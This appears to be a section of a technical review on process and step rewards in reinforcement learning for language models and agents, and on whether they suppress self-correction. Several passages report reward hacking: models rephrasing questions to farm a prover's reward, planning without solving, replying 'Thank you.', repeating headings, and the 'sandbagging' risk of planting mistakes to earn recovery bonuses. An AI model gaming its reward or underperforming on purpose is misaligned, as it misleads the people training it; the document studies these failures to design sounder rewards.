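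Training runs for language models seldom meet the theorem's assumptions exactly. *TACO* (2026) trains agents that call tools, using changes in estimated correctness. It applies these changes to whole trajectories, rescales the results within a group of attempts, and relies on approximate estimates, so it presents the theorem as a "soundness argument" and claims no guarantee for the full method. *Length Value Model* (2026) warns that the guarantee no longer applies directly if the developer updates the potential together with the model, while the vision-language paper cites a proof that the guarantee still holds when the potential changes. These statements are compatible because the terms cancel as long as the number added on entering a state is the same one subtracted on leaving it. Scoring each finished trajectory with a single version of the judge easily ensures this.

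A limitation of pure shaping is that it adds no preference for avoiding a mistake the model later repairs, because it gives traces A and C the same total. The mistake lowers the expected reward only because other trajectories that contain it end like trace B.

### Crediting each step with its own progress

Setlur and colleagues use changes in the chance of success differently in their *process advantage verifiers*, PRMs that predict how much progress a step makes. The chance of success belongs to a separate model, the *prover*, which tries to finish the solution from each point. The reward that drives training is

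effective reward = model's own chance of success after the step + α × prover's progress at the step

where α sets the weight of the progress term. A step gets credit for its own progress but not for the progress of later steps, so gains and losses do not cancel. If the estimates in the table came from the prover, the mistake at step 2 would get −0.4α and the repair +0.8α. Trace C's second step, which starts from the same position as the mistake, would get +0.3α. The model therefore has a reason to avoid the mistake and a reason to repair it, though this use of progress gives up the guarantee that the best behaviour stays the same.

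The prover has to be a different model from the one being trained. If the model were its own prover, the effective reward would be (1 + α) times its chance of success after the step, minus α times its chance before the step. The subtracted part is the same for every possible next step, so rewarding the model's own progress would change only the scale of the update. Setlur and colleagues conclude that a model's own progress adds nothing to an outcome reward.

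A prover that is too strong is no better. In one of their examples, a model solving two equations writes either a sound step or a false one, and a very capable prover reaches the right answer from both, so both steps show zero progress. The careful model from the earlier illustration would be such a prover for trace A. A very weak prover also gives no signal, because it fails from every step. According to their analysis, the model improves most when the prover's progress varies widely among the model's possible steps, and when the prover and the model do not differ too much on which steps are good.

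A suitable prover can be weaker than the model it helps to train. In reinforcement learning, a prover with 2 billion parameters worked best for both the 2-billion-parameter and 9-billion-parameter models, even though both soon overtook it. Training with progress rewards reached the same accuracy as training with outcome rewards alone, with about a sixth as many samples. Setlur and colleagues attribute this to exploration, because a step that makes progress gets credit even if the rest of the attempt fails.

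They also tried rewarding a strong prover's estimated chance of success instead of the change in that chance. The models learned to rephrase the question and never solved it. A strong prover succeeds from a restated question almost every time, so each restatement earned nearly the full reward.

### Rewards based on the worst step

PURE, the method in *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025), bases the reward on the worst step's score instead of the sum of all step scores. Each step's return, the total that training credits to it, is the worst step's score for every step up to and including the worst one, and 0 for every later step.

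Suppose a PRM gives the steps of trace A scores of 0.9, −0.8, −0.5, 0.6 and 0.8. Steps 1 and 2 get a return of −0.8, and steps 3 to 5 get 0. Trace B has the same first three scores and the same returns. The mistake in trace A lowers the return of the steps that led to it, but repairing it brings no reward or penalty. Any outcome reward then makes trace A better than trace B.

This protection depends on the mistake being the lowest-scoring step. If the PRM gave the repair −0.9, all four steps up to the repair would get −0.9. The protection can also fail when several steps tie for the lowest score. For ease of implementation, Cheng and colleagues spread the minimum over the steps with a smooth formula that gives nearly all the weight to the lowest scores. If a judge gives −1 to every step after an error, steps 2 to 5 of trace A share the minimum equally, at −0.25 each. The total is −1, as it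 is for trace B, but the return from step 4 onwards is −0.5, so the repair is penalised.

Cheng and colleagues designed the method to stop a failure they had seen with summed rewards, not to protect repairs. In one of their training examples, the PRM gave positive scores to three opening planning steps and negative scores to some of the solution steps that followed. Summed rewards made the planning more likely and the mistaken solution steps less likely, and the model learned to plan without solving anything. Training with summed rewards collapsed after 25 updates, even when a tenth of the problems also had an outcome reward. By update 80, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was about 30%, below the untrained model's 39.5%. With the minimum instead of the sum, the best versions reached 49.3% without outcome rewards and 53.3% with them.

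This shows that a judge can also err in the opposite direction, by scoring thinking more generously than calculation and so rewarding deliberation that never leads to an answer. Using the minimum delayed such exploits but did not end them. When PRM scores were the only reward, the model eventually produced irrelevant replies such as "Thank you." These scored well because a PRM that reads only the text so far cannot detect that no solution will follow.

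### Rewards that are never positive

Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, derive a step reward from the chance that a solution goes irretrievably wrong. They define a *wrong state* as one from which the solution can no longer reach the right answer. Let h(t) be the probability that step t enters a wrong state, given that no earlier step did. The probability that the solution is still free of one after step t is

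S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t))

They take log S(t) as the potential. Its change from one step to the next is the reward:

r(t) = log S(t) − log S(t − 1) = log(1 − h(t))

Since h(t) is a probability, the reward is at most 0. A perfectly safe step costs nothing, and no step earns anything.

By definition, a solution that recovers from a mistake never enters a wrong state, and the training procedure follows this definition. When a training solution has a right final answer, the PRM learns to lower h at every step, including any mistakes. When the answer is wrong, the PRM learns to raise h at the step marked as fatal. But the PRM's input contains only the steps so far, so it cannot distinguish a mistake that the model will repair from one that the model won't. If 70% of the training solutions with trace A's false total failed because of it, h(2) should be near 0.7, and the reward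 for step 2 would be log 0.3, or about −1.2.

The repair cannot recover any of this loss. S(t) is a product of numbers no greater than 1, so it stays at or below 0.3 after step 4, even though the solution is now almost certain to succeed. A well-trained PRM would give the repair a reward near 0, which does not penalize it.

Whether repairing beats stopping depends on how the PRM scores the wrong alternative. If trace B ended after step 3 without stating an answer, it would lose nothing more, and the repair could at best tie with it. If the model has to write "the answer is 1" as a separate step, the PRM can give that step a high h. At h = 0.95 the reward is about −3.0, and repairing loses less. The incentive to repair thus comes from avoiding a larger loss at the end. It may be strong enough in practice, since a model that Zhang, Shan and colleagues trained with these rewards used reflective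 words more often as training went on.

The derivation uses the form of potential-based shaping, but the guarantee does not hold when these are the only rewards, because there is no outcome reward to preserve and the potential is not zero at the end. The rewards add up to log S(T), where T is the last step, so the model is maximising the PRM's score for the finished solution.

### When paying for repairs rewards planted mistakes

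A reward for repairs creates the opposite risk, that a model makes mistakes in order to repair them. Klassen's slides quote an example of this problem from 1998, in which Randløv and Alstrøm taught a simulated bicycle to ride to a goal. They rewarded it for moving towards the goal but did not penalise it for moving away. It rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point, because each lap included a stretch towards the goal that earned reward again.

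Simple sums have the same flaw. Suppose a model inserts a one-step error into a sound solution and repairs it in two steps, one that points out the error and one that replaces it. Under error cessation, the three steps earn −1 + 1 + 1 = +1. Under potential-based shaping, the judge's estimate might go from 0.6 to 0.2, then to 0.3 and back to 0.6, so the steps earn −0.4 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 0. Wiewiora (2003) states the general result that shaping gives no net benefit for going through a cycle of states. A written solution never strictly returns to an earlier state, because the error and its repair remain in the text, so the three steps earn zero in total only if the judge's estimate returns to its earlier value.

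When step scores are simply summed, though, adding harmless true statements earns more than planting a mistake and repairing it. Three such statements would earn +3. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) similarly notes that repeated step bonuses can favour longer trajectories or a delayed ending. Planting mistakes becomes the better exploit when a repair earns more than an ordinary correct step.

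*SHAPE* (Ai, Shan and colleagues, 2026) identifies such a reward in an earlier method called MRT. The paper describes MRT's bonus for a step as the final outcome minus the chance of success before the step. On the estimates used above, trace A's bonuses are 0.5, 0.4, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.1, a total of 2.7, while trace C's add up to 1.0. Trace A's mistake at step 2 earns 0.4, the same as the correct step that trace C takes from the same position. Ai and colleagues call the danger "sandbagging", meaning that a model lowers its own chance of success to collect bonuses for recovering. The model has a direct incentive to do this only if training credits the mistake with the bonuses that follow it. If each step gets only its own bonus, the reward merely fails to discourage the mistake.

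SHAPE replaces this bonus with the change in the estimated chance of success at each step, after multiplying the later estimate by a factor between 0.9 and 1 that is lower for longer steps. If every step were long enough for the full reduction, the changes would add up to 0.22 for trace A and 0.25 for trace C, so the detour would slightly lower the total. SHAPE estimates the chance of success by making the model answer within a few words. This measures whether the model could answer correctly at that point, so a mistake should lower the estimate even if the model would have noticed it later.

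Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, used one of the largest explicit rewards for repairing a mistake. Their model answers a problem, is told to correct any error, and answers again. Each correct answer receives a reward of 1. Ordinary reinforcement learning had taught the model to keep its first answer, so they added a bonus to the second attempt, equal to 10 times the change in correctness from the first. The table shows the reward for each attempt.

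| First answer, second answer | First attempt | Second attempt, with bonus | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, right | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Wrong, right | 0 | 11 | 11 |
| Right, wrong | 1 | −10 | −9 |
| Wrong, wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If training maximised the sum, a deliberately wrong first answer would be worth far more than a right one. Kumar and colleagues avoided this by crediting each attempt only with its own reward. The first attempt earns 1 for being right and nothing for what follows, so the bonus does not encourage wrong first answers.

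Their results fit this explanation. First-attempt accuracy on MATH500 was 60.0% both with and without the bonus, while second-attempt accuracy rose from 62.6% to 64.4% with it. A model trained only on single attempts did slightly better on its first answer, at 61.8%, but the nine-problem difference doesn't suggest deliberate errors.

In another experiment, Kumar and colleagues did pass credit back to the first attempt, with a discount of 0.8 and a bonus multiplier of 1. The model again learned not to change its answers. This did not test whether the model would plant mistakes, because a wrong first answer followed by a right one would have earned 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, less than the 1.8 for two right answers. Planting a mistake earns more reward than answering correctly twice only when the discount times the multiplier is greater than 1.

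Another solution comes from shaping. The bonus rewards the change between the two answers but not the change from no answer to the first one. If a right first answer also earned the tenfold bonus, two right answers would earn 12 in total and a repaired one 11, so training could safely add up the rewards.

Abbasloo and Cheng (2026), in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, point out that a reward for the final answer alone gives the same score to a model that keeps a right answer and one that discards it and then recovers it. They report that models trained only for accuracy increasingly discarded and recovered right answers. They train a model to answer, argue against its answer, judge the argument and answer again. Training treats both answers as one trajectory, so the first gets credit for what happens later and Kumar and colleagues' safeguard is not available. Instead, a right first answer earns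 a full point of its own. Judging the argument correctly adds 0.4, so a model that gives the right answer and keeps it earns 2.4. A model that starts wrong and accepts a correct challenge earns 1.4. If the first answer and the challenge are both wrong, a right final answer counts double, for a total of 2.4. A planted mistake can therefore at best match the score for keeping a right answer, and only if the model's own challenge is also wrong and it still finds the right answer.

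## Evidence on whether training with step scores reduces self-correction

Step scores can make repairing a mistake less rewarding than stopping, but whether this happens in real training has to be tested. A direct test would train three copies of one model on the same tasks with the same algorithm and change only the step reward. One copy would get only an outcome reward. A second would also get step scores that mark everything after an error as wrong, and a third would get the outcome reward plus step scores that credit repairs. The researchers would then start each trained model from a solution or device state that contains a known mistake and count how often it finishes the task correctly.

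Starting from known mistakes is important because training also changes how many mistakes a model makes, so the number of corrections can fall even when the model improves. Suppose a model makes a mistake in 40 of 100 solutions and repairs 20 of them. After training, it makes a mistake in 10 of 100 solutions and repairs 5. The number of corrections has fallen from 20 to 5, but the model still repairs half its mistakes, and the number of solutions with an unrepaired mistake has also fallen from 20 to 5.

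Counting words such as "wait" is even less reliable. The runners problem contains a "Wait a minute" that retracts nothing, and trace A contains a repair without any such word. Some models can also switch answers without writing anything. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (Cui and Ye, 2026) studied a model that passes its internal state through the same layers many times before it answers. The researchers decoded its preferred answer after every pass. In 32% of cases, the model settled on one answer for at least three passes and later switched to another.

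### Reflection under conditional rewards

Zhang, Shan and colleagues compared several step rewards using the same starting model (Qwen2.5-Math-7B), learning algorithm and set of about 57,000 training problems. Their own conditional reward penalises a step according to the chance that it ruins the solution. Another reward came from a standard PRM that scores each step separately, and a third from PQM, a PRM that learns to rank the steps within a solution. All three PRMs learned from the *Math-Shepherd* data.

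They tracked reflection by counting nine expressions, including "wait", "recheck", "alternatively" and "however", per 1,000 tokens of output. The count rose steadily under the conditional reward, along with accuracy on MATH500, but grew little or not at all under the standard PRM and PQM. The table gives each trained model's accuracy in percent. It also includes PURE, the method based on the worst step's score, and a model that received only an outcome reward.

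| Reward | MATH500 | Minerva Math | OlympiadBench | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PRM | 71.6 | 36.3 | 32.5 | 57.5 | 10.0 | 13.3 |
| PQM | 72.0 | 34.1 | 34.3 | 52.5 | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| PURE | 76.0 | 30.8 | 36.7 | 70.0 | 26.6 | 13.3 |
| Conditional reward | 77.8 | 40.0 | 39.3 | 67.5 | 43.3 | 23.3 |
| Outcome reward alone | 76.2 | 38.6 | 38.0 | 62.5 | 30.0 | 16.6 |
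| Conditional and outcome rewards | 80.4 | 43.0 | 42.1 | 72.5 | 33.3 | 26.6 |

On AIME 2024, the model trained with the conditional reward solved 13 of the 30 problems, compared with nine for the outcome reward, four for PQM and three for the standard PRM. Adding an outcome reward to the conditional one lowered the number solved to ten, although it raised accuracy on every other benchmark, so differences of three or four problems on this contest are weak evidence. The conditional reward's lead over the outcome reward is more convincing because it appears on all six benchmarks, but on MATH500 it is only eight problems out of 500.

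The results for reflection are harder to interpret because the two runs with little reflection had broken down altogether. Under the standard PRM and PQM, the model learned to earn reward by writing long, repetitive text. In one published example, it had to sum the first nine terms of an arithmetic sequence. It reached a wrong value, 9 × 99 instead of 9 × 9, and then printed "Sum of the first 9 terms:" over and over, without correcting the mistake or doing any more mathematics.

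Repetition also lowers the reflection score, because the score is the number of reflective expressions per 1,000 tokens. A 1,000-token solution with four reflective expressions scores 4. If the model appends 7,000 tokens of repeated headings, the score falls to 0.5, although the number of reflective expressions hasn't changed.

The accuracy table may understate the collapse in training with the standard PRM and PQM. Zhang, Shan and colleagues report that MATH500 accuracy collapsed early in training with both, yet the table gives 71.6% for the PRM and 72.0% for PQM. These figures probably come from checkpoints saved before the collapse. If so, the table compares a model that trained successfully for a long time with two that had trained only briefly.

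In a further experiment, Zhang, Shan and colleagues isolated the effect of the reward better by keeping their own judge and changing only the formula that turns its estimate into a reward. If h is the judge's estimate of the chance that a step ruins the solution, the original reward is log(1 − h), and the alternative is 1 − h. With the alternative, the model's answers became very short and reflective expressions disappeared. The model solved four AIME 2024 problems instead of 13.

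This is direct evidence that the choice of step reward can eliminate reflection. It also casts doubt on the idea that a judge suppresses reflection by giving reflective steps low scores. Both formulas use the same judge and rank steps in the same order, so a repair that scores below an ordinary step under one also does under the other. The difference must come from the size of the rewards and how they add up. The logarithm never gives a positive reward, whereas the alternative gives 0.05 to a step with h at 0.95 and nearly 1 to each safe step. This should favour longer answers, but they became shorter, and the paper does not explain why.

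Zhang, Shan and colleagues also applied the logarithm alone to the scores of the standard PRM and PQM, but answers again became very short and reflection disappeared. In all these failed runs, answer length changed drastically as reflection was lost, so the experiments cannot show whether a model that still writes normal solutions would lose the ability to correct them.

The comparison also provides little evidence about the first-error rule. *Math-Shepherd* labels come from rollouts, which often mark a recoverable mistake as right. A PRM trained on labels that mark every step after the first error as wrong could have a different effect. The discussion of reflection also omits the model trained on outcomes alone, so it doesn't show whether the conditional reward increased reflection more than a right-answer reward would.

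### Practising from states that contain a mistake

Lim and colleagues used their restored phone states to directly measure recovery after training. They kept the reward model the same and varied the situations the agent trained on. The agent, a 4-billion-parameter model named Qwen3-VL-4B, proposed eight actions for each recorded situation. The reward model scored them, and training made the agent more likely to choose the highest-ranked ones. None of these actions were carried out on a phone during training.

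Each run used 2,400 situations. Some came from UI-Genie, the ordinary preference data used to train the reward model. Others came from just before or just after an agent's first mistake. Lim and colleagues tested each trained agent on 65 tasks, once from a clean start and once from a state that contained a mistake. The table shows how many tasks each agent completed.

| Training situations | Clean start | After a mistake |
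|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 13 | 14 |
| Ordinary data only | 15 | 11 |
| After a mistake only | 12 | 20 |
| 75% ordinary, 25% after | 15 | 16 |
| 50% ordinary, 25% after, 25% before | 19 | 14 |
| 50% ordinary, 35% after, 15% before | 17 | 17 |
| 40% ordinary, 35% after, 25% before | 18 | 17 |

With ordinary data only, success after a mistake fell from 21.5% to 16.9%, a difference of three tasks, while success from a clean start rose from 20.0% to 23.1%, a difference of two tasks. This apparent trade-off between performing well and recovering from mistakes could be chance. Lim and colleagues used one random seed for each mixture, and in an earlier version of the experiment, two runs that differed only in their seed were four tasks apart after a mistake and two apart from a clean start.

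Training only on situations after a mistake raised the success rate after a mistake to 30.8%. That model solved six more of these tasks than the starting model and nine more than the run with ordinary data. Its success rate from a clean start fell slightly, to 18.5%. Three of the four mixtures beat the starting model on both tests, and the fourth matched it after a mistake and solved six more tasks from a clean start. No single comparison is conclusive, but every run that included situations after a mistake solved more tasks across the two tests than the run without them.

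Reward models of this kind had done no better than chance on pairs of recovery actions, yet an agent seems to have learned to recover from mistakes by training with one. The test pairs may have been unusually difficult because both actions came from working phone agents, and the reward model may still have been able to reject the worse actions proposed by a 4-billion-parameter model. The agent may also have benefited from practice at reading a history that contains an error, regardless of the reward it received.

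Familiarity with the test environment may also account for some of the mixtures' gains. The new situations came from the same simulated phone environment as the test and covered 90 of its 116 task types, so at least 39 of the 65 test tasks were of a covered type. The ordinary data was more general. Familiarity alone would not explain why practice after mistakes improved performance after mistakes but not from a clean start.

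This experiment mainly concerns the choice of training situations, because all the runs used the same reward model. It also avoids the problem that arises when training adds up scores over a trajectory. The agent's eight proposals all follow the same mistake, so the mistake cannot lower one proposal's reward relative to another's. A good repair has a positive advantage whenever the reward model ranks it above the alternatives.

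### Recovery after training on outcomes alone

Models can learn to reflect without step rewards. DeepSeek-R1, from early 2025, is the best-known example. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping*, cite it among models whose mathematical reasoning improved greatly under simple rewards for the final answer, often as self-reflection emerged. These results don't show whether step scores would have increased or reduced that reflection.

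Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) measured recovery itself in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* They compared a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model before and after reinforcement learning with an outcome reward, using two tasks in which they could score single steps reliably. In FrozenLake, a small grid game, they calculated the exact value of every move, assuming perfect play afterwards. In DeepCoder-MT, where the agent writes a program over several turns, they scored each version by the share of unit tests it passed.

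They first took states from ordinary runs and had both models choose the next action 16 times in each state. The trained model chose better on average in only 42.8% of FrozenLake states and 46.8% of DeepCoder-MT states. They then planted a wrong action and compared the models' next actions. The trained model chose better in 65.7% and 67.3% of states, respectively.

| Task | Success after a planted error, before training | Success after a planted error, after training |
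|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | 38.6% | 51.3% |
| DeepCoder-MT | 22.9% | 38.5% |

This is good evidence that an outcome reward can teach an agent to recover. The ordinary states are a useful control because they show that the trained model had not just become better at every step. Average step quality on DeepCoder-MT fell by 0.097 during training, while the reward for the finished task rose by 0.331. The agent appears to have learned to write weaker intermediate programs and fix them later. But a planted error may be easier to notice than one the agent makes itself, so the gain on natural mistakes could be smaller.

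Recovering from a mistake takes additional turns. When Zhu and colleagues allowed only a few turns, the trained models' advantage shrank and on some tasks reversed. This gives developers a reason to want step rewards, since getting a step right is better than repairing it when an agent has little time or its actions are irreversible.

Zhu and colleagues also trained an agent in FrozenLake with exact step values as rewards, and its performance held up much better under tight turn limits. GiGPO, an algorithm that assigns credit to single steps, gave a similar benefit in FrozenLake but not on the software tools of BFCL, where no exact step values exist. These comparisons measure success under different turn limits, so they do not show whether the agents with step rewards recovered from mistakes more or less often. Running the planted-error test on these agents would come very close to the direct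 test described at the start of this section.

### Other experiments that changed the reward

Several other experiments from 2026 compare step rewards with alternatives, but their published results are about exploration, checking or accuracy more than recovery from known mistakes.

*Incentivizing Self-Learning in Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model that can call tools to study before it answers. The runs' settings differed only in the reward and the calculation of the advantage.

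| Training | Trajectories that used a tool |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 36.9% |
| Reward for correct answers | 6.7% |
| The same, with credit for useful tool calls | 7.0% |
| The same, with an added bonus for exploring | 79.9% |

Here the outcome reward caused the loss of exploration. It raised overall accuracy from 51.5% to 74.9%, but the model largely stopped using its tools. Scoring the tool calls neither worsened nor reversed this, probably because step scores can reinforce only the steps a model still takes, and this model rarely called a tool. The exploration bonus, which shrank during training, restored tool use and improved accuracy over the outcome reward alone by 2.0 points on unfamiliar books and 2.9 points on unfamiliar subjects.

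A model also learns nothing from outcome rewards when every attempt at a problem fails, because all the attempts receive the same reward and every advantage is zero. *RLVP* (2026) examines this case with an 8-billion-parameter coding agent that solved almost none of its tasks. The agent's behaviour barely changed under an outcome reward, but under a process reward it ran tests more often, reaching 7.6 times per attempt in one training run and 12.9 in another, while repeated errors and untested edits fell towards zero.

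Step rewards can therefore increase checking rather than suppress it. But this reward directly penalised repeated errors and untested edits, so we would expect those habits to change. An agent can also avoid repeating an error without fixing it, for instance by moving to another file. The agent still solved almost nothing, so the experiment provides no evidence that it recovered from its mistakes.

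In *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026), a data-analysis agent trained with process rewards reached 78.7% accuracy on one benchmark and 64.8% on another, outperforming an agent trained on outcomes alone. Its entropy, a measure of how varied its choices are, stayed around 0.18, while the other agent's fell to about 0.12 after 200 training steps. Higher entropy means that an agent is still trying different things, but it does not show whether the agent is changing its approach after noticing an error or is merely less predictable.

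Step rewards have also had opposite effects on the consistency of reasoning. *Rewarding Novel Deductions* (2026) uses a logic solver to reward new deductions and penalise contradictions in puzzles. Removing the reward for new deductions made the model's reasoning longer and more contradictory, and failed attempts averaged 49 steps. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026), small models trained only on process rewards often contradicted themselves, probably because their reasoning had become longer. Fewer contradictions may mean fewer mistakes or fewer repairs, because a repair normally contradicts an earlier statement, so a test of self-correction would have to measure mistakes and repairs separately.

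Gan and colleagues provide more direct evidence by comparing training with and without a repair probability, and their result favours crediting repairs. But the PRM without a repair probability was also a worse judge in general, with lower accuracy in beam search. The 2.2-point gain in reinforcement learning could therefore come from more accurate scores throughout. Accuracy alone also does not measure whether the trained model repaired a larger share of its mistakes.

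### Whether less backtracking is a loss

Even a clear drop in backtracking would not prove that training had harmed the model. Rewards for shorter answers are a useful comparison because they can reduce backtracking without scoring individual steps.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues trained reasoning models with LASER-DE, which gives a right answer a reward of 1 and a wrong one a penalty of 0.5. A right answer within a target length gets a further 0.5, and a wrong answer that exceeds the target gets a smaller penalty, to encourage the model to keep searching when it has not found the solution. The targets change during training and are longer for harder problems.

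GPT-4.1 mini labelled the kinds of reasoning in a 1.5-billion-parameter model's solutions to AIME 2024 problems before and after training. Backtracking fell from over 30% of the labelled behaviours to just above 10%. The shares of verification and of trying cases one by one stayed about the same, and setting subgoals became slightly more common. The number of backtracking steps fell by more than their share did, because the solutions also became about two-thirds shorter. If the labelled behaviours were equally frequent per token before and after training, that number fell by almost 90%.

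Accuracy did not fall with it in the two smaller models.

| Model size | Average accuracy, before and after | AIME 2024 accuracy, before and after | Average tokens, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 56.9% → 59.3% | 28.9% → 31.5% | 10,177 → 3,092 |
| 7 billion parameters | 73.3% → 74.0% | 53.1% → 55.8% | 8,213 → 3,099 |
| 32 billion parameters | 80.95% → 79.83% | 71.7% → 70.8% | 6,941 → 4,313 |

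Much of the lost backtracking was probably unnecessary. When asked for 1 + 1, the original 1.5-billion-parameter model repeatedly questioned itself, while the trained model simply answered. This is consistent with DeltaBench, whose human annotators marked about two-thirds of reflections as useless. The small decline in the largest model may be chance, or that model may have lost some corrections it needed. Liu, Zhou and colleagues analysed the kinds of reasoning only in the smallest model, so their results don't show which explanation is right.

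A cruder way of shortening answers did reduce accuracy. Cutting off every answer at 4,096 tokens during training and treating the unfinished ones as wrong lowered the smallest model's AIME 2024 accuracy from 28.9% to 19.2%. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, it fell to 24.8%. More than three-quarters of the original model's AIME answers were longer than 8,192 tokens, so training penalized many solutions that might have ended correctly. A step reward that makes answers shorter could do similar harm even if its judge scored every repair accurately.

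The value of backtracking also depends on the task. In *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025) trained very small models (17 million and 38 million parameters) to play CountDown, in which the player combines four numbers with arithmetic to reach a target, and Sudoku, with only about 20 of the 81 cells filled in. For each game, one model learned from records of a search that included its dead ends, and another learned only from correct solutions. At test time, the first model searched and backtracked within one long answer, while the second produced many separate answers and counted as successful if any was right.

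With equal computation, backtracking gave better results than separate attempts in Sudoku but worse results in CountDown. Qin and colleagues found that the CountDown backtracking model had copied the inefficient search in its training data, including the mistakes, while the model trained on solutions had found quicker routes. The quality of the examples may help explain the difference between the games, since the search that produced them solved 98% of the Sudoku puzzles but only 57% of the CountDown problems. Spelling out every step also worsened the CountDown backtracking model's results. When Qin and colleagues removed one step from each search record, so that the model had to work it out internally, backtracking did about as well as separate attempts.

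The comparison favors separate attempts because a program can instantly check answers in both games. On a problem without such a checker, a developer would still have to pick the right answer from the set, whereas a model that backtracks may find and discard its own wrong answers.

Cui and Ye's model had 34% higher accuracy in the cases where it backtracked than in the others, and 72% of the answers it abandoned were the wrong option most similar in meaning to the question. But it switched to the right answer in only 52% of its reversals. The study used 260 multiple-choice questions, and the cases it compared differed from the outset. It did not test whether preventing the model from backtracking would lower its accuracy.

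Preserving backtracking may also help a model gain more from later training. After Qin and colleagues trained their models further with reinforcement learning, those that could backtrack improved at every level of computation and discovered new search strategies. The models trained only on correct solutions became better at answering on the first attempt but less successful when they could make many attempts. If larger models behave the same way, a reward that removes backtracking early could limit how much a model gains from later training, even if accuracy is unchanged at first.

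## Reward designs that leave room for repair

An outcome reward already leaves room for repair because it gives every step of a successful solution the same credit, including any mistakes. Several methods from 2025 and 2026 extend GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) by using a judge to separate mistakes from sound steps, though they vary in how carefully they treat repairs. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, divides the result by the group's standard deviation, and gives every token in the attempt that value as its advantage. If two attempts out of eight are correct, the advantage is 1.73 for each correct attempt and −0.58 for each wrong one. If seven are correct, the advantages are 0.38 and −2.65.

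### Lowering the credit for a repaired mistake

*Good Learners Think Their Thinking* (He, Mu and colleagues, 2025) warns that process rewards can impair trial and error, reflection and self-correction. Its method, TP-GRPO, is for reasoning models that write long thinking followed by a short answer. A prompted judge reads the finished solution and relies on what the model wrote about its own mistakes.

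If the final answer is right, the judge looks for steps where the model identifies a specific error, ignoring checks that find nothing. It traces the error to the earliest step responsible, then labels the steps from there up to the correction by error propagation, except that reflective steps count as right. In trace A, the judge would find the correction at step 4, trace the error to step 2 and label steps 2 and 3 wrong.

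The judge's prompt applies this exception before it tests whether a step is wrong, so the two failed checks in the runners problem should count as right if the judge treats them as reflective. TP-GRPO also overlooks some mistakes, because it keeps only the stretch of error that starts earliest in each solution and cannot find an error that the model never mentions.

The method then merges neighbouring steps with the same label into units called thoughts, so right and wrong thoughts alternate. Each right thought earns *r* at its end and each wrong thought loses *r*, where

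r = α × share of the group's attempts that were right

The last thought gets only the attempt's ordinary GRPO advantage, which we can call A. A token's advantage is the sum of all rewards from that token onwards. Trace A has three thoughts, so the sums are short:

- Steps 4 and 5, the last thought, get A.
- Steps 2 and 3, the wrong thought, get A − r.
- Step 1, a right thought, gets A − r + r = A.

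The same cancellation happens however often right and wrong thoughts alternate. Right steps keep the advantage an outcome reward would give them, and only wrong steps lose credit. This requires merging. If every step had its own reward, step 3 would get A − r + r = A, the same as a right step, and a model could collect more reward by splitting sound reasoning into more steps.

The table shows the advantages in trace A for a group of eight attempts. An α of 0.5 is only an illustration; He and colleagues set α to 1.

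| Right attempts out of eight | Right steps, including the repair | Wrong steps, α = 0.5 | Wrong steps, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.73 | 1.61 | 1.48 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 0.58 | 0.20 | −0.17 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −0.06 | −0.50 |
| 8 | 0 | −0.50 | −1.00 |

On a hard problem, training reinforces a repaired mistake almost as strongly as the repair, because the whole attempt is a rare success. Once the model usually succeeds, training makes the mistake less likely. Unlike potential-based shaping, this design favors avoiding a mistake even if the model would have repaired it. The repair never gets less credit than an ordinary correct step. Mentioning the mistake doesn't reduce the repair's credit, because the deduction applies to earlier tokens.

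### Why abandoned lines in failed attempts get zero

When the final answer is wrong, the model's remarks about its own errors are less reliable, since a fully successful correction would have led to the right answer. TP-GRPO therefore compares the thinking with the short answer that follows. Steps that reappear in the answer keep the full negative advantage, because they led to a wrong result and so must contain an error somewhere. Steps that do not reappear belong to lines of reasoning the model dropped. They get zero advantage, because one of those lines may have been the right approach. This zero advantage resembles the neutral label for exploration by agents.

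When two of eight attempts are right, a failed attempt has an advantage A of −0.58. Under the same alternating rewards, a dropped thought in that attempt receives +0.58 at its end, which cancels the negative reward still to come.

The method treats repairs less favourably when the attempt fails. Suppose trace D matches trace A through step 4, but at step 5 the model divides 98 by 7 and gets a remainder of 2. The short answer would include the sums, the corrected total and the wrong remainder, so steps 1, 4 and 5 get −0.58. The double count and the remainder based on it do not appear in the answer, so they get zero. Training therefore makes the successful repair less likely without penalising the double count. He et al. accept that the method penalises some sound steps in this way, because locating the actual error would require a more capable judge.

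### Results for TP-GRPO

He et al. trained two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, using Qwen3-32B as the judge. The table gives average accuracy in percent on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | Outcome reward only | TP-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 48.1 | 49.6 after 850 updates | 50.1 after 140 updates |
| 7 billion parameters | 63.8 | 65.3 after 400 updates | 67.2 after 214 updates |

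TP-GRPO was more accurate than the baseline with far fewer updates, but the comparison was not fully controlled. The baseline, trained with outcome rewards, collapsed without a penalty that kept the model close to its starting point, so it was trained with that penalty, while TP-GRPO was not. TP-GRPO also discarded attempts that had no process reward, so the number of updates understates how much sampling it needed. For the smaller model, the researchers chose the checkpoint at 140 updates partly because a later one scored lower on AIME 2025, one of the five benchmarks.

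They also trained the smaller model with each half of the method removed.

| Process rewards used | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 28.8 | 22.5 | 0 |
| In right and failed attempts | 33.1 | 25.6 | 140 |
| Only in failed attempts | 30.0 | 25.0 | 58 |
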